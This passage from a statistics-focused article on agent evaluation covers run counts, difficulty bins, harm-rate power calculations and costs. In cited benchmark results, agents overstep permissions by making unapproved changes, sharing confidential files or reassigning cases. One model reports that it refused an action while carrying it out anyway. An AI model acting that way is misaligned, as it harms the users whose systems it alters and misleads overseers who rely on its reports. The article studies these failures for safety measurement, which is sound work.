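The rule is only approximate. With 43 runs, the exact chance of error is 2.4% for a task with p = 0.1 and 6.7% for one with p = 0.3, although both are 0.1 from the edge. The chances differ mainly because p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the first task and 0.21 for the second, while the rule uses 0.16 for both. The rule is good for a first guess at the number of runs, but the binomial sum is better for the final choice.

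A more serious problem is that the rule requires p, which the runs are meant to estimate. Researchers can get a rough value from a small pilot, but some tasks in any large set will probably lie within 0.02 of an edge, and almost no study can include a thousand runs of each. It makes more sense to decide how many misplaced tasks to accept than to try to place every task correctly.

### What a given number of successes can rule out

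Once the runs are finished, an interval gives the values of p that fit the observed count. The simplest interval, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, has zero width when every run has the same result. An exact interval avoids this. Its upper limit is the value of p that gives a 5% chance of the observed number of successes or fewer, and its lower limit is the value that gives a 5% chance of the observed number or more. The two limits form a 90% interval.

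An observed success rate of 0.1 gives an exact interval from 0.018 to 0.283 if it comes from 2 successes in 20 runs, and from 0.040 to 0.199 if it comes from 5 successes in 50. The first interval overlaps the middle bin, while the second ends just below it.

With zero successes, the upper limit has a simple formula. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

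which is roughly 3/n when n is large. After 5 failures in 5 runs, p could still be as high as 0.45. The limit falls to 0.26 after 10 failures, 0.14 after 20 and 0.058 after 50. An agent therefore has to fail at least 14 times in a row before the result rules out p = 0.2 at this level of confidence.

The next table shows which numbers of successes settle the bin, in the sense that the exact interval lies entirely inside it.

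| Runs | Settles "below 0.2" | Settles "0.2 to 0.8" | Settles "above 0.8" | Leaves the bin open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none | none | all |
| 10 | none | 5 | none | 0–4, 6–10 |
| 20 | 0 | 8–12 | 20 | 1–7, 13–19 |
| 50 | 0–5 | 16–34 | 45–50 | 6–15, 35–44 |
| 100 | 0–13 | 28–72 | 87–100 | 14–27, 73–86 |

This is a stricter test than the one in the first table. A task with one success in 20 runs is probably in the lowest bin, but it could be in the middle one. Researchers can still assign such a task to the bin that contains its observed rate, as long as they treat the label as a guess.

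In real agent data, many differences on single tasks remain uncertain. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on 507 simulated business tasks. The observed pass rate changed on 417 tasks, but the 95% interval for the change excluded zero on only 164 of them. Even 164 may be too many, because they used the simple interval, which counts going from 0 successes in 20 runs to 4 in 20 as a real change. Under Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on an estimated standard error, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time.

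### Would the same tasks look hard a second time?

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how similar two lists of hard problems would be if they measured the same model twice. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, 1,023 competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection, and labeled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of its runs. These were not agent tasks, since each run was a single written answer with no tools or environment to act in.

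They measured the similarity between two lists of problems with the Jaccard index, which is the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 problems have 77 in common, the lists contain 123 different problems in all, and the index is 77/123, or 0.63. That is about the agreement they predict for 8 runs per problem.

| Runs per problem | Predicted Jaccard index | Share of one list that reappears on the other, if equally long |
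|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84% |
| 40 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93% |
| 242 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | 97% |

Agreement stays above 0.80 from about 40 runs onward. The last two rows are projections, because the predictions are based on data with only 128 runs per problem.

The calculation begins with the chance q that a problem with a given p gets the label "hard". With 8 runs, 10% of the runs is 0.8, so the model must fail all eight times. For a problem with p = 0.1, q is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Two independent measurements both label it hard with probability q², which is 19%, and at least one does so with probability 2q − q², which is 68%. Chakma and colleagues averaged these two quantities over all the problems and divided the first average by the second to get the predicted index:

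J = average of q² / average of (2q − q²).

The averages depend on how the true values of p are spread over the problems. The estimate of this task distribution uses the 128 runs of each problem and allows for the noise in the observed rates.

They recorded predictions for two numbers of runs they had not yet tried, then measured the problems twice at each. For 40 runs, they predicted an index of 0.813 (interval 0.770 to 0.853) and measured 0.845. For 64 runs, they predicted 0.840 (interval 0.798 to 0.879) and measured 0.874. Both results fall inside their intervals. The predictions were about 0.03 too low each time, so planning with this method would lead to a few more runs than necessary. This is good evidence that the binomial model describes repeated answers by this small model, but weaker evidence that it describes agents, whose runs can share a broken server or a leftover file.

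A simpler model, in which every problem has the same p, produced lists of the right length but was wrong by 0.19 to 0.53 on earlier measurements. So the length of a list is a poor guide to how well it will repeat. That depends on how many problems lie near the threshold.

More runs don't always improve agreement. The predicted index is 0.742 with 10 runs but 0.723 with 19, and its graph has a sawtooth shape because successes come in whole numbers. A hard problem can have at most one success in 10 runs, a rate of 0.1, and still at most one in 19, a rate of 0.053. Between 10 and 19 runs, the estimate gets more precise, but the effective threshold gets stricter until the twentieth run allows a second success.

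Bins with edges at 0.2 and 0.8 have the same problem. With 10 runs, a task with p = 0.1 lands in the middle bin 26% of the time. With 11 runs, it needs three successes instead of two to land there, and the chance drops to 9%. This improvement is mostly offset by more errors in the other direction, because a task with p = 0.3 now also needs three successes to stay in the middle bin, and its chance of falling out rises from 15% to 31%.

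Chakma and colleagues also compared two ways of using 128 runs. One pools them and computes a single pass rate. The other splits them into four batches of 32 and labels a problem hard only if it counts as hard in all four. The threshold is the same for both, because 12/128 equals 3/32. Pooling gave an index of 0.877 and splitting 0.791, a difference of 0.086 with an interval from 0.038 to 0.135. Requiring every batch to agree drops problems just under the threshold whenever one batch happens to go well. An agent study that collects its runs in several sessions should therefore add up the successes across sessions and assign each task to a bin once.

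The study began as a response to a claim by Chen, He and Zhao that some hard problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model barely improves on them even when training rewards its correct answers. They had combined labels from five separately trained copies of a model. When Chakma and colleagues applied the same rule for combining labels to 292 problems with a measured pass rate of at most 0.1, it kept only 74. Each copy on its own gave between 145 and 150, and a different way of combining the five copies gave 228. The copies also disagreed less than it seemed. With 32 runs per problem, lists from different copies had an agreement index of 0.751, but two lists from the same copy had an index of only 0.798. Measuring one model twice therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between copies. Before concluding that two agents have different hard tasks, it helps to check how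 much one agent's list changes on a second measurement.

The rule also excluded 218 problems because the model had earned no reward on them during training. When the model later attempted each one 128 times, it solved 116 of them at least once. Training changes the model, so chance may not explain all of these cases, but the result is consistent with the upper limits above, which also imply that a short string of failures is weak evidence that p is zero.

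Two lists can also agree without being accurate, because both can omit the same problem. With 8 runs, a problem with p = 0.1 belongs on the list but has a 57% chance of being left off each time.

### When a hard set shrinks with more runs

There is less evidence from agents. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) sorted 381 tasks by difficulty. The tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents work on self-contained copies of websites such as an online shop. Each of five models attempted every task five times, using the same simple agent. A task was hard if all 25 runs failed, easy if all 25 succeeded, and medium otherwise.

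With only one run per model, 188 tasks were hard. With five, the number fell to 158, so 16% of the tasks that had looked hard moved to medium. The easy set shrank from 38 tasks to 14. (The one-run counts for the three sets add up to 375, so six tasks are missing from them.)

Part of this change comes from correcting bad luck, but part comes from the definition, which becomes stricter with each added run. Suppose all five models have p = 0.05 on a task. The task looks hard 77% of the time with one run per model, and 28% of the time with five. With enough runs, only tasks that none of the models can ever solve would remain. Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge that the hard set was still shrinking at five runs. The batch rule in the mathematics study has the same defect. A bin with a fixed edge, such as 0.2, avoids it because more runs make the bin's membership more accurate without emptying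 it.

They then gave agents written plans for the 158 hard tasks, and the agents solved 45 of them at least once. They credit the planning, since agents without plans had failed all 25 runs on each task. But the agents with plans had 180 runs per task, from nine pairings of models, four styles of plan, and five runs of each combination. Even if plans have no effect, agents attempting a task with p = 0.01 have a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row and an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 180 runs. Planning may well have helped, but a fair test would give the agents without plans 180 more runs too.

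The set of 158 contains only tasks that all five models failed, so it is also not any one agent's hard bin. Depending on the model, 213 to 268 tasks had five failures in five runs, and 81 to 103 had mixed results. After five failures in five runs, p could still be as high as 0.45, so many of those tasks could belong in a middle bin that starts at 0.2.

### Why "8 to 16 runs" answers a different question

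Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found that 8 to 16 runs are enough for a stable measurement on simpler agent tasks, and about 32 on harder ones. This is useful advice about the quantity they measured, the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in single-run results that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from the agent's inconsistency on the same task:

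intraclass correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks).

A value near 1 means the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the others, while a value near 0 means that knowing the task barely helps predict whether a run will succeed.

The study ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning and often several tools. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest questions, the correlation was 0.648 with two runs per question, 0.587 with 8, 0.574 with 16 and 0.561 with all 64. The paper treats the correlation as settled by 8 to 16 runs. On the 26 hardest questions, the correlation fell from 0.428 to 0.304 and took about 32 runs to settle.

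Noise explains most of the decline. Mustahsan and colleagues used the variance of the observed pass rates as the variance between tasks, but noise inflates the observed variance when there are few runs. Adding the noise expected with fewer runs to their 64-run figures for the easiest questions gives about 0.64 for two runs and 0.58 for eight, close to what they found.

The correlation can be stable even when a fair number of tasks are in the wrong bins, because it is calculated over the whole set of questions and errors on individual questions partly cancel. Each task's bin depends only on that task's own estimate, so the errors don't cancel there. A task with p = 0.15 is wrongly placed in the middle bin 34% of the time with 8 runs and 21% of the time with 16 runs.

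Advice about comparing average scores also doesn't establish how many runs a single task needs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one run per task, an agent's average score typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points from one round to the next. From this they calculated that about nine runs per task would usually detect a two-point difference between agents, and 36 runs a one-point difference. Nine runs reduce the typical error of the average to 0.5 points, but for a single task that the agent solves half the time, they leave a standard error of 17 points.

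Repeated runs are needed even when the model's temperature is set to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that small numerical differences in the hardware and software still cause runs to differ. Over ten rounds at temperature 0, the share of tasks one agent solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

### The answer depends on how many tasks lie near an edge

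Suppose two agents each face 100 tasks. The first is very consistent, with p = 0.05 on 45 tasks, p = 0.95 on another 45 and p = 0.5 on the last 10. The second has p = 0.15 on 40 tasks, p = 0.3 on 40 and p = 0.5 on 20. Multiplying the number of tasks at each p by the corresponding chance in the first table, then adding the results, gives each agent's expected number of misplaced tasks.

| Agent | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
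|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks near an edge | 21 | 8 | 1.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Many tasks near an edge | 30 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 4.6 |

No single number of runs per task is right for every study. A number that worked for one agent may be far too small for another on the same tasks. Ten runs per task can sort one agent's tasks into bins more accurately than 50 runs can for another agent.

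When the true values of p are spread smoothly across an edge, a simple approximation shows how slowly the errors disappear. The expected number of tasks on the wrong side of one edge is

about 0.8 × (tasks per unit of p near the edge) × (standard error at the edge).

Suppose 100 tasks have solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 20 runs per task, the standard error at the 0.2 edge is 0.089, so about 7 tasks land on the wrong side of that edge and about 14 are misplaced across the two edges. Cutting the total to about 7 takes 80 runs per task. More runs narrow the range around each edge where tasks are likely to be misplaced, but some tasks still fall within it.

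Published results suggest that agents differ a good deal in how many tasks are hard to place in a bin. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks mentioned above. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on 47.5% of them. Twenty successes in 20 runs imply a p of at least 0.86, so nearly half its tasks are safely in the top bin. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time on 10.9% of the tasks and never on 10.7%, which leaves 78% with mixed results. Some of those are safely in the middle bin, but Qwen probably has many more tasks in doubt than Opus does.

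*Bank-World* (2026) shows a similar contrast in agents that attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. In one setting, the Gemini model had mixed results on 19 tasks and solved none on all eight attempts, while the model Sol had mixed results on 12 and solved 8 on all eight attempts. A task with mixed results doesn't necessarily belong in the middle bin, since one success in eight is a rate of 0.125.

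With very few runs, agents look more consistent than they are. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed runs by 22 models on 108 tool-use tasks, with three runs per task. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 65.0% always failed, 12.5% always succeeded and only 22.5% had mixed results. But a task with p = 0.2 fails three times in a row 51% of the time, and three failures are compatible with any p up to 0.63, so these figures can't establish that few tasks lie near the edge of a bin. Some of the pairs that always failed surely belong in the middle bin, but three runs can't show which.

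A pilot is therefore a better basis for choosing the number of runs than a figure from another benchmark. Researchers could run each agent 20 times on a random sample of the tasks, estimate how its values of p are spread, and calculate how many tasks a given number of runs would misplace. This is essentially the method of Chakma and colleagues, applied to accuracy instead of agreement. Every agent in a comparison should get the same number of runs, so that number should be chosen for the agent with the most tasks near an edge. Without a pilot, 50 runs per task seems a reasonable starting point for edges at 0.2 and 0.8, because it places tasks at least 0.1 from an edge correctly at least about 96% of the time. Twenty runs may be enough if the agents nearly always solve or nearly always fail most tasks, but 5 runs are too few for almost any study that relies on bins.

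## How many runs the harm rate needs in each bin

A study can place every task in the right difficulty bin and still have too few runs to compare harm rates. Harm is usually rarer than success, and an agent that causes harm in one run of a task often causes none in the next.

### Damage in some runs but not in others

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often agents do damage when they repeat the same task. Its benchmark, AgentRelBench, has 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support systems. Every run starts with a fresh database. When the run ends, software compares the database with its starting state and counts any change the task doesn't permit as damage.

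In one task, the agent is asked to reopen an incident and advance a change request that needs approval from an advisory board. No approval is on record, so the agent should only reopen the incident. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused but made the unauthorized change anyway. A grader who read only its final message would have counted those runs as safe.

The study has 2,128 runs of nine models, mostly with 8 to 32 runs per task. Khurdi used four of the models to develop the tasks, held back three for a test with rules fixed in advance, and added Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for exploration. Models from all six families caused damage in the approval task, but no model caused damage in every run of any task.

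An audit with one run per task therefore misses much of the damage. Among the development models, 13 model-task pairs had damage in at least one of 8 runs, and a single run of such a pair would miss it 80% of the time on average. For the held-out models the figure was 57.5%, but it comes from only five pairs. Khurdi had required at least eight and reports the result as underpowered. The 57.5% also drops to 49.4% if pairs with more damage get more weight. The weakness of the 80% figure is that Khurdi tuned the tasks on some of the development models.

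Even eight runs give a poor estimate of how often a given pair does damage. On the approval task, Qwen3 32B did damage in 3 of its first 8 runs and 1 of 16 later ones. Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 of 8 to 12 of 16. Most pairs did no damage in any run, but by the formula for zero successes, a pair with no harmful runs out of 8 could still have a harm rate of up to 31%, with one-sided 95% confidence. The limit is 17% after 16 clean runs and 9% after 32.

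Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did damage on 7 of 20 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, did damage on 1 of 20. Khurdi warns against concluding that capability reduces damage, because the models also differ in family, training data and alignment methods. The number of damaging tasks also doesn't fall steadily across the models in the middle of the range. On its one damaging task, Opus did damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs of the task for a 95% chance of seeing any damage.

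Some tasks probably do fail every time. Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce damage in some runs but not all, but other benchmarks include tasks that failed in every run. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendar, document and chat services. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared confidential files in all ten runs of one task when it had instructions for using the services. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) had models control a simulated robot arm, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lit a candle just below a cotton curtain in all ten runs.

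### Telling two harm rates apart

Suppose two models have true harm rates of 10% and 15% in some bin. The usual planning standard is 80% power, meaning that 80% of such studies would detect the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If all runs are independent, the number needed from each model is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates and p̄ is their average. For 10% and 15%, this gives 686 runs per model in that one bin. The last column of the table allows for repeated runs of the same task, as explained below.

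| True harm rates | Independent runs per model | Runs per model at 10 per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 199 | about 580 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | about 1,270 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 | about 2,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 | about 6,700 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,841 | about 11,200 |

Comparing rare harms takes many runs, even when one model's harm rate is twice the other's. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% takes more than ten times as many runs as detecting an increase from 10% to 20%.

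### Ten runs of one task are worth less than one run of each of ten tasks

The figure of 686 assumes that each run brings fresh information. Repeated runs of one task don't quite do this, because some tasks tempt an agent more than others. If a study happens to include a few tempting tasks, running them again doesn't correct for that bad luck. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average over n tasks with m runs each into two parts:

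variance = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance within tasks) / (n × m).

More runs per task reduce only the second part. For harm as for success, the intraclass correlation gives the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance, compared with the same number of independent runs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback*, a 2026 study of code editing, gives it as

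design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation.

Khurdi estimates a correlation of 0.212 for damage, pooled over 100 model-task pairs. With 10 runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.212, or about 2.9. Each model therefore needs about 2,000 runs in the bin instead of 686 independent ones, which is 200 tasks at 10 runs each. The next table shows the same comparison of 10% with 15% for other numbers of runs per task.

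| Runs per task | Tasks needed per model | Total runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 686 | 686 |
| 2 | 416 | 832 |
| 5 | 254 | 1,270 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 173 | 3,460 |
| 50 | 157 | 7,850 |

With fewer than about 146 tasks per model, no number of runs is enough. The reason, explained in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), is that repeated measurements of one item are equivalent to at most 1/correlation independent ones. At a correlation of 0.212, the limit is 4.7, and ten runs of a task are equivalent to 3.4 independent runs. The limit was much lower in that study, which wasn't about agents. Language models rated the same items ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

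The correlation is uncertain. Khurdi found 0.124 in the development pool, and the pooled 0.212 covers five different models. A rough calculation from the published counts gives about 0.6 for Mistral Small 24B alone and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. At 0.6, comparing 10% with 15% would take about 4,400 runs per model instead of 2,000. These estimates rest on three damaged tasks for Mistral and one for Opus, so they mainly show that a study should use a pilot to check any correlation it borrows from another benchmark.

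Ignoring the correlation can make the intervals in real comparisons much too narrow. Li and colleagues ran each agent five times on each of 24 safety tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 took unsafe actions in 23% of its runs, with a 95% interval from 8% to 40%. If the 120 runs had been independent, the interval would have been about 15 points wide instead of 32. GPT-5.4's rate was 7%, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

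In Alt's study, six models made ten runs of each of eleven hazardous tasks in each of two settings, controlling a robot either through a text log or in a simulator. The share of unsafe runs was 38% with the text log and 47% in the simulator, with 640 runs in each setting. Alt treats the task as the unit of replication and gets a p-value of 0.19 for this difference. A test that treats the runs as independent gives about 0.002, because it ignores how much the difference varies from task to task.

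The design effect matters when researchers want to generalize from the tasks they tested to similar ones. If they care only about a fixed set of tasks, the variance between tasks doesn't add to the error of the estimate, and repeated runs can give more information than independent ones. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports this for the success rate of a small coding agent on 128 tasks with four runs each. The agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed most of the tasks, so the variance within tasks was 34% of what the binomial formula gives.

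The same reasoning would apply to harm if two models ran identical tasks. At a correlation of 0.212, about 540 runs per model would be enough to distinguish a 10% harm rate from a 15% one on those particular tasks. But a bin usually contains different tasks for each model, and one model may have a higher harm rate because its tasks happen to be more tempting. A stratified study therefore normally has to allow for the variance between tasks.

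### Bins with too few tasks from one model

Few tasks are hard for a strong model and few are easy for a weak one, so filling those bins takes a large task set. In the opening example, only 20% of the strong model's tasks were hard for it, so getting 200 hard tasks would take a set of 1,000. For the weak model, 30% of tasks were easy, so getting 200 easy tasks would take a set of about 670.

Khurdi's data show the problem. The table groups the 20 tasks into bins by each model's observed pass rate and gives the average harm rate of the tasks in each bin. It uses the same runs to calculate the pass rates and the harm rates, which a real study should avoid.

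| Model | Pass rate below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 38% (2 tasks) | 10% (6 tasks) | 2.1% (12 tasks) | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% (1 task) | 0% (3 tasks) | 2.3% (16 tasks) | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no tasks | 0% (2 tasks) | 0.9% (18 tasks) | 0.8% |

Over all tasks, Mistral's harm rate is about four times GPT-OSS's. In the easy bin, the only one with a fair number of tasks from both, the rates are almost equal. But all of the harm in that bin comes from the approval task, and without it all three models would have a rate of zero there, so the similar rates are weak evidence that difficulty explains the overall gap. In the middle bin, all of Mistral's harm also comes from one task. In the hard bin, there is nothing to compare with Opus. Khurdi does not rank the models, partly because they ran on different providers' systems.

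The averages in the table give each task equal weight. Opus ran the approval task, the most dangerous one, 32 times and most of the others 8 times. If every run counted equally, Opus's harm rate in the easy bin would be 2.5% instead of 0.9%, only because of those extra runs.

A large number of tasks from one model can't make up for a small number from the other. If a bin has 180 tasks from the weak model and 20 from the strong one, the comparison is about as precise as one with 36 from each. More typical bins are also too small to detect small differences in harm rate. With 30 tasks from each model, 10 runs per task and a correlation of 0.212 between runs of the same task, the true harm rates would have to be about as far apart as 10% and 25% for the study to have 80% power.

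Researchers should set a minimum number of tasks per model in each bin before they look at the harm data, and report that no comparison is possible in bins that fall short. Merging neighboring bins gives more tasks but brings back the differences in difficulty that the bins were meant to remove. Adding tasks that are hard for the strong model is a better solution if suitable ones exist. If only the middle bin has enough tasks from both models, the result applies to tasks of medium difficulty, not to tasks that a model almost never solves.

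### Harm per run and harm per action

A strong model's hard tasks are probably longer than a weak model's, as noted at the outset, and a longer run gives an agent more occasions for harm. If each action has an independent chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in k actions is

harm rate per run = 1 − (1 − h)^k.

With h = 1%, the harm rate is 9.6% for a run of 10 actions and 14.9% for a run of 16. Two models that are equally likely to do harm at each step could therefore show almost exactly the difference between 10% and 15%, only because their runs differ in length. A study with 2,000 runs per model would probably detect this difference, and the researchers might attribute it to a greater tendency to do harm rather than to longer tasks. The same arithmetic applies to a whole deployment. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) calculates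 that an agent with a 5% chance of an unsafe outcome per task has a chance above 92% of at least one unsafe outcome over 50 tasks.

One response is to divide the harm rate by the number of actions. The table shows the result for the six agents that Li and colleagues ran in the OpenClaw harness with full instructions. The last column is only a rough guide, because the average number of tool calls covers all 44 tasks in the benchmark, while the harm rate covers only the 24 safety tasks.

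| Model | Unsafe runs | Tool calls per run | Unsafe runs per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13.5 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 14.1 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 23.6 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 11.8 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 14.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 8.6 | 8 |

GLM-5 is tied for the highest harm rate per run, at more than three times GPT-5.4's, but the two have similar rates per tool call. This similarity doesn't show that they are equally careful, because an agent that reads the same file twenty times makes many harmless calls, which lower its rate per call without making it any safer. GPT-5.4's runs were short partly because it refused some of the tasks.

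The two measures can also disagree when models are matched on solve probability. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts, each of which may end the run in success, in a safe stop or in harm. If each attempt has chance s of success and chance e of harm, and the agent never stops safely, the probability that the run ends in harm within K attempts is

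F(K) = e/(e + s) × [1 − (1 − e − s)^K].

Within 10 attempts, an agent with e = s = 0.01 does harm in 9.2% of its runs, and an agent with e = s = 0.10 does harm in 44.6%. With no limit on attempts, both do harm in half of their runs and succeed in the other half. They would then fall in the same bin and have the same harm rate per run, although the second is ten times as likely to do harm on each attempt, because the first makes more attempts before its run ends. A harm rate per run is therefore hard to interpret without the step limit and the typical length of a run.

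Published results often lack the information needed to convert one measure into the other. Of the 102 agent safety evaluations that Bouke audited, 53 count only whole runs, episodes or tasks, or don't state a budget in the unit they use for attempts. The 102 evaluations use 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes, and rates in different units can't be compared directly.

The number of real opportunities for harm is a better denominator than the number of runs or actions. In its mathematical analysis, *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts the points at which an agent could break a safety rule that still applies, rather than conversation turns. Opportunities are easiest to count when the researchers plant the hazards themselves. A task with one approval gate has one planned opportunity, however many files the agent reads on the way, so harm per run and harm per planned opportunity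 are nearly the same.

Some agents never reach the hazard. One of Alt's tasks tested whether the robot would stop and report a spill after a planned spill of bacterial culture during a transfer. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra declined the transfer in the two settings where they controlled the robot step by step, so the hazard never arose and Alt excluded those 40 runs. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how the models react to a spill, but it could hide useful caution if the models declined because they foresaw one. Evaluations should report how many runs never reached the hazard for each model.

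Even a count of opportunities doesn't measure how much damage each one leads to. In one run of Khurdi's benchmark, Mistral Small 24B reassigned 189 customer cases that it had no permission to touch, which counts as a single harmful run. The share of harmful runs is still a sensible main measure for comparing how readily two models do harm, provided that the tasks in a bin offer both models about the same number of opportunities. Where they don't, researchers should also report harm per opportunity and be cautious about a difference that appears in only one of the two measures.

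## What the runs cost and where to spend them

The cost of a study is the number of runs multiplied by the price of a run:

cost = models × tasks × (solve runs + harm runs) × cost per run.

A study that compares 2 models on 200 tasks, with 40 solve runs and 10 harm runs per task for each model, needs 2 × 200 × 50 = 20,000 runs. Of these, 16,000 are solve runs, which only measure how hard the tasks are. If the models differ in price, the cost per run in the formula is the average of the two.

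Even 20,000 runs allow only a fairly coarse comparison. If solve probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 120 of the 200 tasks belong in the 0.2 to 0.8 bin. By the same power calculation used for the harm rates above, 10 harm runs on each of those 120 tasks can distinguish a harm rate of 10% from one of about 17%, but not from one of 15%.

### What a run costs in 2026

The prices for running coding agents come from *Claude Code vs. Codex*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The table multiplies them by 10,000, one model's share of the 20,000 runs.

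| Model and reasoning effort | Cost per run | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum | $0.18 | $1,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | $1.20 | $12,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum | $2.25 | $22,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | $2.49 | $24,900 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | $5.12 | $51,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | $7.51 | $75,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | $44.22 | $442,200 |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, these figures are average costs at the providers' list prices, based on three attempts at each of 322 tasks.

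Comparing Fable 5.2 at high effort with Haiku 5.5 would cost $97,600 ($75,100 for Fable and $22,500 for Haiku). With Fable at maximum effort, the total would be $464,700, although Fable scores slightly lower on the index at maximum effort (56) than at high effort (58). A study of how people use the model at maximum effort would still have to pay for that setting, because it is part of the agent configuration. The Fable figures are also for a configuration that can switch to another model after a safety refusal. A harm study should turn this off, or at least record it, because otherwise some results will partly reflect a different model.

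The cost of a run depends heavily on the task. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) ran agents on 21 small web-programming tasks, three times each. The 63 runs cost $75 with Claude Fable 5.1, about $1.19 each, and $3.31 with GLM 5.3 Flash, about 5 cents each. On Artificial Analysis' coding tasks, Fable 5.1 costs $11.70 per run at maximum effort. Long office tasks cost even more, at $17.79 per task for Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). At that price, 20,000 runs would cost about $356,000. By comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run.

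A budget should be based on the mean cost per run, not the median, because a few very long runs can account for much of the bill. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists medians, such as $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.19 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These are useful for comparing models, but multiplying them by 20,000 runs would probably underestimate the total.

The harness can affect the cost of a run as much as the model does. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) calculated from list prices that the same machine-learning job on the same model cost $0.08 per run in the harness pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the gap came from the prompt cache, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. At those prices, 20,000 runs would cost $1,600 in pi and $37,200 in Claude Code. But changing the harness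 can change p, so researchers should choose one before the study begins and use it throughout.

Fable 5.2 at high effort takes about 31 minutes per run and Haiku 5.5 about 1.3 hours, so the study above would take roughly 18,000 hours, or a little over a week with 100 runs going at once. The formula leaves out both this time and the cost of checking transcripts for cheating and harm.

### What 60,000 runs showed

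Bjarnason and colleagues made three times as many runs as this budget covers. They ran each of three models ten times on all 500 tasks, in every combination of two harnesses and two temperatures. The 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. Each run averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls.

Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation on single tasks was much larger. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time, leaving about 37% with mixed results. For the stronger model Devstral-2 in the other harness, the same calculation gives 27%. Measuring this variation requires more than one run of each task.

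Runs of the same task diverge early, usually within the first 1% of their text. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django. Then one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Restarting several times from a saved, half-finished run would save money, but it can't replace fresh runs. The restarted runs would share the early choices that often decide the outcome, so their results would agree more than those of fresh runs.

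### More tasks or more runs per task?

The variance of an average score has the same two parts as the variance of a harm rate. Milletarì and Kundu write it as

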